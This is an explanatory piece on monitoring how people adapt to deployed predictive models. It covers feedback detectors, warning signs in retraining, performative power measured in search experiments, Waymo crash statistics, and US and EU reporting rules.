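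The formula assumes that the rating affects everyone in the same way. If a poor rating pushed half of borrowers into default and frightened the other half into paying on time, the two effects could cancel out and the test would detect no effect. Random assignment is also unacceptable for many decisions. No hospital should choose at random which patients get palliative care instead of treatment. A lender could limit the harm by randomising only among applicants close to its cut-off, but would then learn only about those applicants.

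This method detects the effect of a prediction on the person who receives it, but would miss a change in who comes to the system. CheckerBoard, a detector from a 2024 paper by Gower-Winter and colleagues, is designed to detect that change. It withholds some cases from the ordinary model, groups them by a feature, and gives every case in a group the same prediction. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the groups' predictions. For example, a spam filter might let short messages through and block long ones, then do the reverse. If spammers respond, short messages will become more common before the swap and less common after it. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow this pattern.

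The researchers tested the detector mostly on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. It worked better when swaps were further apart, because the feedback had more time to build up. In some settings without feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, although the researchers had set the statistical threshold at 1%. They regard this as a good result for a drift detector, but a company that ran such a test every month could get two or three false alarms a year. Detection also became less reliable as the ordinary model handled more of the cases. A company therefore has to give deliberately arbitrary predictions to a fair number of people, and it will be tempted to include too few.

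### Model updates that stop shrinking

A company that retrains its controller regularly can get another warning sign from its old models. The proof of the retraining theorem shows that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, and β and γ describe the loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use this to compare each model with the stable one. Applying it to a model θₖ and its predecessor gives

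|θₖ₊₁ − θₖ| ≤ (εβ/γ) × |θₖ − θₖ₋₁|

The theorem guarantees convergence only when εβ/γ is below 1, which makes each update smaller than the last. If an update is at least as large as the one before, the guarantee doesn't hold, and retraining may never converge.

The table applies this to the shop, where c is the number of buyers who learn to stay away for each extra dollar.

| Shop | Successive price changes (dollars) | Size of each change relative to the last |
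|---|---|---|
| c = 1, buyers adjust fully before each retraining | 20, −10, 5, −2.5 | 0.5 |
| c = 1, monthly retraining, buyers adjust halfway each month | 20, −5, −1.25, −0.3 | 0.25 |
| c = 3, starting a dollar above the stable price | −2.5, 3.75, −5.6, 8.4 | 1.5 |

The shop can calculate the ratio without knowing c, and in the third case it would notice by the second update that something was wrong. The second case shows that when habits change slowly, people's response looks weaker than it is.

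This test is an inference from the theorem, not an established method.

 

Noise can cause a false warning. If sampling error moves each retrained price by about a dollar, the updates in the first row will shrink to about two dollars and then vary at random, with many larger than the one before. The shop can measure this noise by refitting its model on several random samples of the same data, and ignore updates no larger than the noise.

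Outside drift can look like this too. If the town gains six willing buyers between retrainings, the price will eventually rise by two dollars at each retraining. The updates never shrink because the stable price keeps moving, as in Lee and Zrnic's partially performative model. Comparison with a similar town where the price stays fixed would reveal the growth in buyers.

The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks with very different weights that make nearly the same predictions. Engineers could compare successive networks' predictions on a fixed set of cases rather than their weights, but the inequality would then be only a rough guide.

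Shrinking updates don't show that the end point is good. The shop in the first row passes the test at every step and settles at $33.30, where it earns less than it did before it had a model.

### Measuring how far a company can steer people

A company that can barely change what people do has little adaptation to monitor. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure this influence. Take a group of people U and a set F of changes that the company could make to its algorithm. Let z(u) be person u's data now, and z_f(u) what the data would be if the company made change f. Then

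P = the largest value, over all f in F, of the average over U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here dist is any suitable measure of how much the data differ, such as the difference in hours of video watched, and E is the expected value. Performative power is therefore the largest average change that the company could cause. Hardt and colleagues prove that if performative power is close to zero, a model fitted to existing data in the ordinary way has close to the lowest possible performative risk. In their theoretical model, competition reduces performative power, and the ability to treat each person differently increases it.

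The effect of any one change in F is a lower bound on P, so a regulator can start with any change it can measure and doesn't need to find the most powerful one. Hardt and colleagues use a 2015 study of search adverts by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. The search engine ranked adverts by a score, so the two researchers could compare adverts that narrowly won the first slot with adverts that narrowly missed it. Moving from slot two to slot one added 0.0048 clicks per view to a base of 0.0233, an increase of about 21%. Applying this result to all users at once assumes that the adverts one person sees don't affect what another person clicks.

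A later paper, *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), measured the effect of position without any help from the search engine. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random, and over five months they made about 57,000 searches on Google and Bing. Moving Google's first result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added adverts or shopping boxes, on searches where these normally appear, clicks fell by 66%. The effect of position seemed even larger on Bing, but participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate.

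The experiment is relevant to a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner sketch what the 66% could mean for a rival shopping site. They assume that 80% of the site's visitors from search engines come from Google, and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. After reducing the effect by a fifth to be cautious, they calculate that Google would be able to influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30%, of the site's search traffic. A regulator would have to replace the two assumed shares with the site's own figures.

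These studies measured what people click within seconds. The extension chose a new arrangement for each search, so participants had no chance to learn that the top result had become worse and start scrolling past it. Repeating the experiment every year would show whether people were coming to rely on the top result more or less. A company's power also doesn't necessarily cause harm, since the company can use it to move a better result to the top. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure of power to identify markets that deserve closer study.

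### Why crash counts arrive late

Fatal crashes are the outcome that matters most for cars, but they are too rare to give an early warning. If they happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A company with no fatal crashes in n miles can therefore be 95% confident only that its rate is below 3/n.

Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it was no worse. After 50 million miles without one, its true rate could still be six times the human rate. By the time the fleet has driven 300 million miles, the company will probably have changed the software several times, so the data will combine different software versions and drivers with different amounts of practice.

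Monitoring can detect a change in the rate of a common event much sooner than a change in the rate of a rare one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise, a comparison of two equal groups needs roughly 1,650 events in the group with the lower rate, whatever the event is. If other drivers cut in front of the taxis 20 times per 100 miles, each group needs to drive about 8,200 miles. If the event is a crash that happens about once in 800,000 miles, each group needs to drive about 1.3 billion miles. Real events cluster by place and weather, which makes both distances longer.

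Monitoring therefore has to start with behaviour such as cut-ins, hard braking and glances away from the road. The company won't know at first how well these predict crashes. It should check as crashes accumulate, because a measure that works for one version of the software may not work for the next.

### Waymo's crash record

The most recent comparison of crash rates, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The study covers 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles. Injury crashes were 81% less common than for human drivers, and crashes involving no other vehicle were 85% less common.

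The 68% reduction is based on 64 crashes, so the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

The researchers also had to decide which crashes to count. People fail to report about half of all crashes, while companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. After removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents, the team had 736 crashes across all companies and judged that a person would have reported only 22% of them. A stricter or looser judgment would change the 68% figure, but probably not enough to remove so large a difference.

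The result is a total for four years, so it doesn't show whether other road users changed how they treated the cars over that time. It could reflect a good deal of adaptation, since it counts crashes on real roads shared with other drivers. The four years also ended before the Wall Street Journal reported that Waymo had made its cars more assertive.

IIHS criticises the federal reporting system that supplied the data. Companies must report crashes, but not how many miles their cars drive or whether a person was driving. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" if driverless fleets grow much bigger.

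### What US law requires companies to report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, sets the rules in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order took effect on 16 June 2025 and expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. It applies to the companies that NHTSA names, and covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

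| | Partial automation | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle is towed away |
| Report the following month | Nothing further | Other crashes with damage above $1,000, and smaller ones if the automated car was the only vehicle or struck something |

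A company that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The order counts a car as involved if it contributed to a crash between other road users, for example by braking. That could include some crashes that result from people adapting to the car, but only if someone notices the car's part in them and the company hears about it.

In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA responds to requests to change these rules and leaves them unchanged. The agency declined to collect near-misses because reporting them would be extra work for companies. It also declined to collect total mileage because it doesn't intend the order for comparing companies. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

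Those choices make sense for finding faulty cars, but they leave out most early signs of adaptation. A car can work as its maker intended while people around it learn to take more risks. The 2025 changes also removed from the reports many minor crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary automated car. A rise in these crashes could be one of the first signs that drivers were misjudging how the cars brake. NHTSA does use the reports to judge whether makers have designed for foreseeable misuse, which could include drivers learning to ignore a warning.

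NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. A separate planned rule, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, would set tests for automated driving and identify metrics for predicting and tracking its safety. The metrics could include behavioural measures, but the entry doesn't specify any.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its future inputs. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days.

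The feedback clause wouldn't clearly apply to a controller that stays fixed while people learn to exploit it. The monitoring duty is broader, but it doesn't specifically require a company to measure people's behaviour or keep a comparison group that isn't exposed to the controller.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, some systems that allocate work, and safety components in road traffic management, which might include learned speed limits. Ordinary feeds and rider fares are generally not on the list, and cars come mainly under separate vehicle-approval law. Under the original text, these duties were to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so the date for a particular system depends on the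 amendment's final form.

Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, which covers feeds, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks of their services every year, including risks from recommender systems and from deliberate manipulation by users. They must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its legal duties, which they can do without estimating how a ranking has changed what people watch or post. Researchers may be better placed to estimate that. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators can request a platform's internal data to study the risks of its service.

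### What to do after an alarm

The quickest response is to stop retraining. In the shop with c = 3, this ends the growing price swings at once, though it may leave the shop with a bad price. It also helps with diagnosis, because if the data keep changing while the model stays the same, the cause must be slow adaptation or an outside change. But freezing a controller doesn't stop people from exploiting it, and it gives them more time to learn how.

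If the trouble began with a particular update, the company can return to the previous version, provided it has kept that version working and tests it on current data first. Rolling back the update does not undo the habits people formed while it was in use. The shop's lost customers would not all return in the first week, and drivers who expect an automated car to leave room may keep pulling in front of it.

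A company that wants to keep retraining can avoid swings by making smaller changes. If the shop with c = 3 moved only halfway to each price that its model recommended, its price would go from $21 to $19.75 and then to $20.06, close to the stable price of $20. It would still earn only $400 a week there, when a price of $12.50 would earn $625, because smaller changes don't correct the shop's mistaken model of its customers.

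When people have a good reason for what they are doing, the company has to change the incentive behind it. Uber's fixed surge bonus made short trips worth accepting, and a music service could let listeners finish a pop song without recommending more pop as a result. People will adapt to the new incentive too, so the company should start a new plot of behaviour against time since the change.

### When everyone has met the controller

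Monitoring becomes much worse at detecting adaptation once everyone has been exposed to the controller. Suppose automated taxis have operated in every town for ten years. New drivers have grown up around them and learned from their parents how much room the taxis leave. A plot of these drivers' behavior against time since first exposure would start at the adapted level and stay flat, and the company could easily conclude that people don't adapt.

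Records from before the launch are a poor guide to what the roads would be like now without the taxis. If outside causes shift the rate of near-collisions by about 10% a year, in a direction that varies unpredictably from year to year, then after nine years an estimate based on the old rate is uncertain by about 30%. Small random changes to the taxis' behavior would still reveal the effect of leaving a slightly longer gap, but not the overall effect of introducing the taxis.

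A long-term holdout avoids this for as long as the people in it stay unexposed, so the company has to set it aside before the launch is complete. A company without a holdout could withdraw the taxis from a few towns and wait for drivers there to lose their habits. It would have to guess how long to wait, unless it had measured in an earlier trial how quickly those habits fade.
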